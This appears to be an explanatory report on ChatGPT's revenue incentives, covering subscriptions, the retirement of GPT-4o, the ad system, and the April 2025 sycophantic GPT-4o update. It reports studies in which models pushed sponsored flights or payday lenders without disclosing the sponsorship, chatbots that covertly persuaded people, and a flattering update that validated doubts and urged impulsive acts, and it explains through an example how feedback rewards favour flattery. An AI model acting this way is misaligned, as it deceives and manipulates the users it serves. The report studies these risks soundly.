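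Ayrin's case is good evidence that subscription revenue doesn't depend on how much time subscribers spend using ChatGPT. OpenAI was losing money on the Pro plan because of people who used it constantly, while she paid the full fee and cost the company almost nothing. But she was paying for something that no longer did much for her, so her case is poor evidence that the fee aligns OpenAI's interests with its customers'. A gym also profits from members who never come. Her complaint does support OpenAI's argument, because ChatGPT's excessive agreement made it less valuable to someone who had been deeply attached to it.

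The argument is weakest where attachment keeps people from cancelling. OpenAI receives the same fee, and churn in the formula falls by the same amount, whether a subscriber stays because ChatGPT improves their work or because they would grieve losing it. Emotional reliance, an attachment that harms a person's wellbeing, relationships or obligations, could therefore be profitable even though the person would be better off cancelling.

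### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

This kind of attachment became visible in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most ChatGPT users' menus. Turley told Heath that OpenAI removed it because most people found a long list of models confusing and OpenAI wanted to choose the right one for them. He said saving money was not the reason. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan kept the old models because OpenAI expected its most demanding users to want them.

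OpenAI had underestimated how many people on cheaper plans felt the same way. One Reddit user wrote that they were afraid to talk to GPT-5 because it felt "like cheating". Others missed GPT-4o as a tool. OpenAI later said that some Plus and Pro users had wanted more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

Within days OpenAI decided to restore GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In January 2026 subscribers were still the only users who could open the model menu, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). OpenAI may have limited access simply because running an old model for hundreds of millions of people is expensive, but the limit meant that free users who were attached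 to GPT-4o had to pay a monthly fee to talk to it again.

Turley promised notice before any future retirement and said OpenAI would bring some of GPT-4o's warmth to GPT-5. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

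Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). Developers could still use it through the API. Some people who lost access were distressed enough to build their own substitutes, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

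The 0.1% figure understates the group's share of people who could choose the model. If OpenAI counted all users, and about one in eighteen was a consumer subscriber, then nearly 2% of subscribers were still selecting GPT-4o on a given day. The revenue at stake was still small. Even 0.1% of all 900 million weekly users, each paying $20 a month, would bring in only $18 million a month. OpenAI's monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

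By retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI showed that it was willing to upset some of its most attached customers, which is evidence that it does not protect attachment in all circumstances. But it waited until few people were choosing GPT-4o and it had given the newer models some of the same warmth. OpenAI has not reported how many former GPT-4o users cancelled after 13 February, which would show how much that attachment was worth in subscription fees.

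## When does advertising in ChatGPT earn more from more use?

Advertisers pay OpenAI when ChatGPT shows an ad or somebody clicks one, but some kinds of use bring in much more than others. Ad revenue rises most reliably when people start more chats about things they might buy. Making those chats longer adds less. OpenAI also bars ads from many of the emotional conversations that critics worry about most.

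### How OpenAI chooses an ad

OpenAI engineers Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam described the ad system in a post on 21 October 2026. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system relies on a custom language model called the orchestrator. This model is separate from the one that answers the user.

The orchestrator summarizes the conversation and writes one or more search queries based on what the person might want to buy. Search Engine Journal gives an example from the post, in which a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator might search for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two subjects. The system then retrieves ads that fit the query, filters and scores them, and enters the best ones in an auction. If it finds no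 suitable ad, it shows none, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome".

OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. In the textbook version, each advertiser bids the most it would pay for a click, and the system multiplies that bid by the chance of a click. Suppose one company bids $5 and 0.5% of viewers would click on its ad, while another bids $4 and 1% would click. A thousand displays are worth up to $25 from the first company and up to $40 from the second, so the lower bidder wins. It pays just enough to match its rival, which is $25 for ten clicks, or $2.50 each. Because the winner's price depends on the runner-up, advertisers have little reason to understate what a click is worth to them.

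Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising products, told AdExchanger for *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that the company's ad scoring also includes the quality of an advertiser's web page and how distinctive its offer is. The orchestrator evaluates whether an ad would be useful to the user before it factors in what the advertiser would pay.

Ads appear below ChatGPT's reply. The blog post *How ChatGPT serves ads* examined data traffic from the phones of consenting users and found that ads arrive as separate labeled objects in the same stream as the answer. That supports OpenAI's description of how ads are delivered, but it can't show whether ad revenue affects how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answer.

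If a user has personalization switched on, the orchestrator can also use nonsensitive information from past chats to choose ads. Awan gave the example of someone who had talked about hiking shoes and, days later, saw an ad for a discount on them while asking for help with a work email. OpenAI can therefore earn money from an interest revealed in one chat when the user returns to chat about something else, which gives it another reason to want the user back. Search Engine Journal reports that personalized ads are not available at first in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

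### Who sees ads, and where

OpenAI can show ads to adults on the Free and Go plans and to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business plans don't see them. OpenAI also doesn't show ads to account holders who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18.

When OpenAI started testing ads in February 2026, it barred them from appearing near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The rule on mental health now seems somewhat narrower. Datta told AdExchanger that the system shows no ads when people discuss their own mental health, but might when they are learning about mental illness in general.

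Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

### Which kinds of use raise revenue

Revenue from ads sold by the click is the product of six factors:

ad revenue = users × chats per user × share of chats with commercial intent × ad load × click rate × price per click

Ad load here means the share of commercial chats that carry an ad. The values in this table are invented except for the price, which is within the $3 to $5 range that OpenAI recommends for an advertiser's first maximum bid.

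| Factor | With more return visits | With longer conversations | Example, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Rises | Unchanged | 1 million |
| Chats per user | Rises | Unchanged | 30 |
| Commercial share | Little change | May rise, if people get around to a purchase | 20% |
| Ad load | Little change | May rise, since more replies can carry an ad | 25% |
| Click rate | Little change | Little change | 1% |
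| Price per click | Unchanged | Unchanged | $4 |

These million users start 30 million chats, of which 6 million are commercial and 1.5 million carry an ad. They click on ads 15,000 times, and OpenAI earns $60,000, which averages 6 cents per user, 0.2 cents per chat and 1 cent per commercial chat.

If each chat contains three messages, OpenAI could increase the 6 cents in several ways:

| Change | Revenue per user | Extra messages per user |
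|---|---|---|
| 20% more chats | 7.2 cents | 18 |
| Chats twice as long, with ad load rising to 35% | 8.4 cents | 90 |
| Commercial share rising to 30% | 9 cents | 0 |

In this example, longer chats bring in more revenue than extra visits, but they also need five times as many extra messages. An extra message earns about 0.07 cents in a new visit and 0.03 cents in a longer chat. Longer chats would earn as much per message only if the number of ads rose in proportion to their length. That is unlikely, because a conversation about hiking shoes usually stays on that topic and so offers few new products to advertise.

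Neither change would bring in enough ad revenue to cover its computing costs, assuming the same illustrative 0.2 to 2 cents a message used earlier for subscriptions. OpenAI would earn more by attracting a larger share of shopping questions, which in this example adds 3 cents per user without any extra messages.

### Between a social feed and a search engine

A social network typically charges advertisers per impression (each display of an ad), so extra scrolling brings in money even if nobody buys anything. A search engine typically charges when someone clicks an ad, often just before a purchase. It can earn well from a person who searches for "waterproof hiking boots", clicks and leaves.

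In Digiday's *‘Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place’*, Awan said ChatGPT was not the same as "a discovery platform feed or pure search". People state what they want, as they do in search, but as in a feed, they may stay for a long time and see ads for things they weren't looking for, such as the shoe discount in the email chat.

OpenAI first charged for ads by the impression, as feeds do. Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?* put the launch price at $60 per thousand impressions, similar to premium television, with a minimum commitment of $200,000 for some advertisers. At that price, OpenAI earned 6 cents each time it showed an ad, whether or not the user noticed. On 5 May 2026, it added the option to pay by the click. Its announcement, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), said a click can show that an ad "was relevant and helped someone move forward". OpenAI said that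 by the end of August, most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or outcomes.

This change makes attention alone less valuable. At $4 a click, 1.5% of viewers have to click an ad for it to earn the original 6 cents per view, and it earns nothing from people who ignore it. Awan told Digiday that showing an irrelevant ad was now "our risk to take". OpenAI therefore gains little from padding a conversation with replies just to show more ads, whereas it might have gained more under impression pricing.

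In outcome-based campaigns, the advertiser names a goal, such as a purchase or a sign-up, and the system looks for people likely to complete it. Under the click-billing option, OpenAI charges for the click even if the person buys nothing. But an advertiser that sees few sales will lower its bids or leave, so over time OpenAI's revenue depends on whether users buy.

So far, people who arrive at online shops from ChatGPT ads buy less often than people who arrive from Google ads. A working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, described in Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026), found that a paid visit from ChatGPT brought American online shops $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 for a paid visit from Google Search. Only 0.37% of the ChatGPT visits ended in a purchase, compared with 1.17% of the Google visits. Dividing revenue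 by purchases gives average orders of roughly $240 for ChatGPT and $210 for Google, so the ChatGPT visits brought in less revenue because fewer of them ended in a purchase.

A shop that pays $3 for a visit worth $0.89 loses money unless the customer comes back. Some advertisers do better. OpenAI cites an online retailer whose sales over 28 days were three times its ad spending. But the average result suggests that OpenAI has more to gain from sending shops visitors who are more likely to buy than from sending more of the same kind.

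OpenAI still has some reason to lengthen chats when advertisers pay per click. Someone who has spent twenty minutes comparing boots may be more likely to buy than someone who asked one question. A click also doesn't always end the visit. In the traffic that *How ChatGPT serves ads* recorded, the ad's link opened inside the ChatGPT app.

OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which let users click on an ad and chat with an assistant that answers from the advertiser's material. An OpenAI executive called this the future of advertising in AI products, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. The advertiser guide offers campaigns aimed at views, clicks or conversions, none of which are priced by the length of a conversation. If OpenAI charged sponsors by the message, it would earn more directly from longer chats.

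### How much advertising earns

ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue was about $100 million in March 2026 and reached $1 billion by the end of August. Heavier use explains little of this increase. Weekly users rose from more than 900 million in February to more than 1 billion in late August, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Most of the growth must have come from new countries, more advertisers and a higher ad load.

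The measured share of conversations with ads rose quickly. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026) reports that the research company Comscore found ads in 3% of American conversations about video games in March and 47% in June. The share for toys and hobbies rose from 5% to 24%. Comscore used a panel of volunteers on personal computers and didn't report how many conversations it counted, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In a separate test in July, the software company SE Ranking submitted about 50,000 commercial prompts and received ads with 26% of them.

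The August figure is about 2% of OpenAI's total run rate this autumn. It comes to roughly $1 a year per weekly user, while a Plus subscriber pays $240 a year.

OpenAI aimed to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, a target that Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* said would become "harder to hit". Even if ads had earned money at the August rate since their launch in February, they would have brought in less than $0.6 billion by the end of August. OpenAI would then have needed an average annual run rate of nearly $6 billion from September to December to reach its target.

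The latest figures show that ChatGPT's advertising has expanded, but not how much it earns. In October, OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, and offered ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by PYMNTS, reported that the advertising results were unclear when OpenAI presented its third-quarter results to investors in November.

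### Where future growth would come from

New Street Research, an investment research firm, expects "commercial chats" on ChatGPT to rise from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030, and the share of all chats that carry ads to rise from 20% to 28% over the same period. Digiday, which reported the forecast, didn't define a commercial chat, and the calculation depends a little on the definition.

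If it means a chat that carries an ad, total chats would be about 230 billion in 2026 (45.9 billion ÷ 0.20) and about 1,360 billion in 2030 (380 billion ÷ 0.28). The number of chats with ads would grow 8.3-fold, as total chats grow 5.9-fold and the share with ads grows 1.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which lets us split the effect of multiplied factors into shares, 84% of the growth comes from more chats and 16% from the higher share with ads.

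A commercial chat could instead mean any chat about a possible purchase, with 20% and 28% being the shares of those chats that have ads. Chats with ads would then grow 11.6-fold, and 86% of that growth would come from an increase in the number of chats. Under both definitions, New Street forecasts that growth will come mainly from more use.

Even if ChatGPT's user base doubled by 2030, the forecast 5.9-fold increase in chats would require each user to start about three times as many. If New Street counts only chats in countries where OpenAI sells ads, some of the increase could come from countries where ads began late. The forecast is an outside estimate, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has a target for chats per user.

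More chats alone wouldn't get OpenAI to $100 billion in annual ad revenue by 2030, which AdExchanger describes as its goal. Asked whether the figure was real, the OpenAI executive declined to comment because of the planned stock-market listing. If commercial chats are the ones with ads, a $1 billion run rate over 45.9 billion of them is about 2 cents per chat. To produce $100 billion from 380 billion chats, OpenAI would have to earn about 26 cents on each, roughly twelve times as much. The increase would have to come from higher click prices, better-matched ads or several ads in one chat. New Street cautioned that its current estimate of about $5 per click might already be too high.

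### Why emotional conversations earn little

A two-hour conversation with ChatGPT about a user's depression produces no ad revenue, because OpenAI excludes such conversations from advertising. On a free account, prolonging the conversation therefore only adds computing costs, unless it benefits OpenAI later. A social network that shows ads to unhappy people can earn more when they keep scrolling. Awan told AdExchanger that OpenAI doesn't use ads to keep people on ChatGPT for longer, and the company's financial incentives in these conversations are consistent with his claim.

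The exclusion depends on the system recognizing the subject. Users may talk about loneliness, a failing marriage or a one-sided attachment to the chatbot without ever framing it as a question about mental health. Money worries can even attract advertisers, and financial companies' share of American ad spending on ChatGPT rose from 2% in April to 13% in September, according to Sensor Tower data in Digiday. OpenAI could also narrow the list of excluded topics, since it introduced the restrictions as part of a test and said that it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature".

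An emotional conversation can also earn money indirectly if it leads someone to return for chats that carry ads. Suppose Ben, the Sunday user from the earlier example, has a free account and spends his 60 messages talking about his divorce. OpenAI shows him no ads during that conversation, so at 1 cent a message it spends 60 cents and earns nothing. But he has come to rely on ChatGPT, so he also uses it during the week for three short shopping chats, which cost another 9 cents and each carry an ad. At about 2 cents per chat with an ad, OpenAI earns about 7 cents from him and loses 62. At the 26 cents implied by the 2030 goal, it would earn 79 cents, a profit of 10 cents.

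## Could advertising change how ChatGPT answers?

Advertising could change ChatGPT's answers even if no advertiser edits them, because OpenAI decides how the assistant behaves and now earns more from some conversations than from others. No public evidence shows that this has happened. But in experiments, language models often favor a sponsor when a company asks them to, and most people don't notice.

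### The promise of answer independence

OpenAI's central promise about advertising, which it calls **answer independence**, is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. When it began testing ads on 9 February 2026, OpenAI said three things "will always remain true": answers stay independent and unbiased, conversations stay private, and people keep meaningful control.

Time spent is not on that list. In January, OpenAI put its statement about time spent under the heading "Long-term value". In February, it used the same heading for a passage about ads that help people discover products, though it has not withdrawn the January statement. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, objects that OpenAI's principles describe a present approach without a commitment to keep it. That seems unfair as a criticism of the promise about answers, which includes the word "always", but it is a reasonable criticism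 of the one about time spent.

The promise clearly rules out paid mentions in an answer. It's less clear whether it rules out choosing a version of the model because that version increases ad revenue. Advertising would then influence how ChatGPT answers in general, even though no ad influenced any particular answer.

OpenAI offers two kinds of evidence that it keeps the promise: the system's design, in which a separate model selects the ads, and its own March report that ads had not affected its trust metrics. That report came 45 days into a test in one country, and OpenAI did not define the metrics or cite an outside check. Even if the report is accurate, it shows only that ads had not affected users' trust in ChatGPT, and users might keep trusting it even if its answers had become biased in ways they couldn't see.

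### How ad revenue could reach the assistant

The simplest way advertising could change ChatGPT's answers is by influencing which model versions OpenAI releases. Suppose two versions get equal ratings for helpfulness, but one brings in 3% more ad revenue because it mentions things to buy slightly more often. If OpenAI chose the higher-earning version twelve times in a row, with the same gain each time, ad revenue per user would rise by 43%, though users might not notice any single update. Subscribers who pay to avoid ads would get the same altered answers if OpenAI gave them the same model. OpenAI hasn't said whether staff see ad revenue among the results of its A/B tests. Records of the results they saw before each release would show whether they do.

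Advertising could also influence the follow-up questions ChatGPT asks. "What's your budget?" helps someone choose a laptop, and it also helps the ad system match an ad to them. A slanted question can change which product the user ends up with. For example, a sponsor's headphones might be the most comfortable, while a rival's have the best sound. If the assistant asks only whether the user prefers comfort or battery life, someone who cares most about sound could end up with the sponsor's pair.

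*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested whether a model's choice of question could favor a sponsored product. One model asked a simulated shopper a question, and the shopper answered honestly. A second model then chose between two products without knowing which was sponsored. It chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases after a neutral question. The figure was still 40% when Li told the first model that the platform benefited from one product but that it should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's. The test was small and involved no real shoppers.

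ChatGPT makes follow-up offers, but no public evidence connects them to advertising. A researcher could test for a connection by sending the same shopping requests from accounts with and without ads, then comparing how many questions ChatGPT asks and which product features those questions mention.

A warmer tone could raise ad revenue by getting people to reveal more about themselves, since details from one chat can help select ads in a later one. But OpenAI gave its newer models some of GPT-4o's warmth before it showed its first ad, so warmth alone isn't evidence of a commercial motive. A test in which OpenAI varied the tone and counted the resulting ad revenue as a benefit would be better evidence.

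Comscore measured a rise in ad load, which is the best-documented change. Showing more ads doesn't change an answer, but it makes each shopping conversation worth more to OpenAI, so OpenAI gains more from a model that starts more of them. Outsiders can track ad load by repeating a fixed set of prompts every month.

In all these cases, the ad could remain separate from the answer and clearly labeled. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that the major chatbot advertising systems documented so far keep ads visibly separate from answers. It warns that commercial influence becomes harder to locate, disclose and audit once it enters the process that generates the text.

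An outsider could still test for favoritism toward particular advertisers. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a shoe brand in 12% of relevant answers before the brand starts advertising and 15% afterwards, while a rival that doesn't advertise goes from 12% to 14%. The rival's increase shows roughly how much a model update or a change in fashion contributed, which leaves one percentage point that advertising might explain. Distinguishing that one-point difference from chance would take about 80,000 answers, half from each period. SE Ranking's test in July was more than half that size, so a test this large is feasible. It would not detect a warmer tone or a general increase in talk about shopping, because neither favors a particular brand.

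### What models do when a company asks them to favor sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message, to encourage each model to favor certain airlines without requiring it to. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

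Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose requests suggested wealth and to 49% of those whose requests suggested a low income.

In another test, the user asked to book a flight on a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and in 89% of those cases it didn't disclose the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights from any model, so a check of factual accuracy would have missed the bias.

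GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, even when the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interests. Telling a model to ignore sponsors may therefore be a poor safeguard. Keeping sponsor information from the model that writes the answer should work better, and OpenAI's use of a separate model for ads makes that possible.

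*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The openly available models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, that rate fell to 1.0%, and the rate for the OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero. This short request removed almost all of the bias, at least when the model was given both prices.

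The results were less reassuring when a user described financial distress and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o named or mentioned such lenders in all 200 trials. The scoring program counted any mention, even a warning, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the rate by less than two percentage points.

Such numbers depend heavily on test details. Maier and colleagues first measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, where the original results implied about 65%, because the model judging the replies ran out of space before giving a verdict. In both studies, researchers wrote the instructions to favor sponsors. The results show how models might behave if OpenAI broke its promise, but they are not evidence that it has.

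### Whether people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied the effect on people by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they would receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favored any products, and which ones.

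| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

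Accuracy here is the share of the books a participant named that were actually sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

Putting sponsored books first in the chat made no statistically significant difference compared with search. The large increase came when the model promoted the books in its replies. ChatGPT's current ads appear below the answer, so they are much more like the placement test than the persuasion tests. Answer independence therefore protects users from the form of advertising that had by far the largest effect in this experiment. Labels would be a poor substitute because they lowered the rate by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance.

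An earlier experiment also found that people often miss ads inside answers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot on top of ChatGPT and gave 179 people a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% of participants noticed no ads. People rated answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Once they learned about the ads, they called the practice manipulative.

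### Hitzig's resignation and other criticism

Zoë Hitzig, who had worked for two years on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned on the day the advertising test began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She objects that OpenAI is building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules", though she doesn't consider advertising immoral and expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. She worries most about the personal things, such as medical fears and religious beliefs, that people told ChatGPT partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda.

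Hitzig also wrote that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be under way". She based this on reports that OpenAI optimizes for daily active users, and added that it "likely" does so by making the model more flattering. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* presented both points as fact. Hitzig claims no inside knowledge of either in her essay, though readers of the article might take them as insider testimony. OpenAI's published principles don't rule out optimizing for daily users.

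She proposed three remedies:

- Businesses that use AI to do valuable work could pay a surcharge that funds free or cheap access for everyone else.
- OpenAI could keep advertising but accept a board with binding authority over which conversational data it may use for ads. The board would include independent experts and representatives of users.
- A trust or cooperative could control users' data, with a legal duty to act in their interests.

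That month, Altman responded to a related attack from Anthropic, whose Super Bowl commercials showed ads interrupting private conversations with a chatbot. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), he said that OpenAI "would obviously never run ads" in that way, and that advertising brings AI to people who can't afford a subscription. Hitzig accepts that ads can widen access, but Altman's argument leaves open her main question of who would stop OpenAI from changing its rules later.

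Parmy Olson predicted in a Bloomberg column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, that OpenAI will probably keep its promises about answers and privacy in the short term but struggle to keep the one about time spent. She argues that OpenAI could make ChatGPT slightly more charming and justify the change internally as making it friendlier, and that outsiders would find the change hard to detect. To show the temptation, she cites Meta's report of 8% more engagement and 22% more ad revenue in the second quarter of 2025. If revenue rose in proportion to engagement, however, higher prices, more ads or better targeting must have added a further 13%. The comparison with Meta is also weaker now that most ChatGPT advertisers bid for clicks or outcomes.

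Olson also points out that about 630 former Meta employees worked at OpenAI in October 2025, roughly a fifth of its staff. They would know how to increase engagement, but their time at Meta doesn't show that OpenAI asked them to.

*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't tell whether OpenAI has tilted ChatGPT's answers toward a product, because they can't inspect the training data or later adjustments to the model. The Center wants regular independent audits, a ban on paid influence over answers, and a strict separation between the teams that work on ads and those that train the model to serve users. Separation would directly address the risk that OpenAI chooses model versions for their ad revenue, since staff who never see revenue data can't select for it.

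The Center also predicts that ads will move into the answers themselves. It cites an OpenAI post, but that post describes only an ad that users can ask questions about. Putting ads in answers would be technically easy, though. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes PILA, a system that rewrites a finished answer to include sponsored content without changing the underlying model. To use such a system in ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to abandon answer independence openly or break it secretly.

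### How long have such promises lasted?

In 2024, Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Center, and described advertising as a last resort. OpenAI announced its ads in January 2026, after a year in which it burned about $8 billion in cash, according to Olson. Calling ads a last resort left room to use them later, so Altman didn't break a promise. But his strong personal dislike of ads didn't stop OpenAI from turning to them less than two years later, when it needed more money.

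OpenAI's commitment to answer independence is firmer than the position Altman reversed, because the company has stated it publicly and repeatedly, with no exceptions. Breaking it would also expose OpenAI to accusations of deceiving consumers, whereas Altman was free to change his mind. But OpenAI set the rule itself and can rewrite it. Altman's reversal is a good reason to want outside enforcement, though it is only weak evidence that OpenAI is biasing answers now.

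Hitzig's main precedent is Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. Facebook later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, found that privacy changes advertised as giving people more control had made private information public. Hitzig blames gradual pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement. The case shows that a company can abandon explicit promises even after hundreds of millions of people depend on its product. It is weaker evidence that advertising would change an assistant's advice, because the promises Facebook broke were about data and governance.

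Google is a closer comparison, since its search engine also answers questions beside paid results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 results pages on which Google's AI had written a summary. Only 164 carried a sponsored search ad, and none had one inside the summary. Most of the queries were informational or trend-related, so these figures are weak evidence about shopping searches. Maier and colleagues report that Google began extending ads to these summaries in May 2025. The Decoder says that Google's search ads have become more intrusive every quarter, without giving measurements. If that is right, Google's history suggests that a company can keep ads separate from answers for decades while giving ads more and more of the page.

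### Would users' distrust protect the answers?

OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep its promise. Advertisers pay to reach people who are asking ChatGPT for advice, and people who stop trusting that advice will stop asking for it. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) includes this effect in an economic model of a chatbot company that sells both ads and subscriptions. In the model, a more capable assistant makes ads more valuable, but users also lose more when ads interfere with its help. If OpenAI biased ChatGPT's answers, it could damage its much larger subscription business to help a small advertising business.

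After Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had sponsors, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that worries about trust and objectivity were the most common theme in a survey of 48 people.

But users' distrust can only restrain a company if they discover what it is doing, and the experiments suggest that few would discover it by themselves. Most of the participants who had kept their book still kept it after learning the truth. Disclosing advertising can even reduce trust. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which users trusted the AI less when a product they had asked about was labeled as advertising. A company that hides its influence avoids that loss of trust until somebody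 exposes it.

The financial incentive to bias answers also grows with advertising's share of OpenAI's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that secretly biased answers would raise ad revenue by 20%, and that exposure would cost OpenAI 5% of its total revenue for a year. Ads made up 2% of revenue this autumn, so the bias would add only 0.4% to the total and would lose money if the chance of exposure in a year were above 8%. If ads made up a quarter of revenue, the bias would add 5%, so OpenAI would not lose money even if exposure were certain.

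## Why did OpenAI release and withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025?

OpenAI released the update because users in a trial liked it and, according to employees, came back to it more often. It began withdrawing the update four days later because ChatGPT had become excessively flattering. Some OpenAI testers had said before the release that the new version felt wrong.

Most of the public evidence comes from three accounts. OpenAI published a brief explanation within days, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a much fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported how OpenAI made the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

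### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases a version of GPT-4o that staff call GG |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts rolling out the next version, HH |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout finishes, and Altman says it "improved both intelligence and personality" |
| 26 and 27 April | OpenAI monitors usage and feedback while users complain |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery |
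| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts putting GG back, which takes about 24 hours |

One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI said the update also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI could change the system prompt quickly because that didn't require retraining the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. In the old one, OpenAI told ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe", and in the new one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, at first blamed the old prompt, but OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about vibes was not the cause. The AI newsletter Interconnects pointed out that OpenAI had also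 changed the model itself.

### How the training changed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, including signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

For HH, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving fresher training data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

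An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to put their savings into the cereal café. One possible answer explains the risks, and another praises the idea. The primary signal gives the candid answer 8 points out of 10 and the flattering one 6. The feedback signal gives them 4 and 8. If *w* is the weight on feedback, each answer's total is

(1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × feedback score.

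| Weight on feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 |

When the weight on feedback passes one third, the flattering answer scores higher overall than the candid one. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, even though the primary signal still gives the candid answer a higher score.

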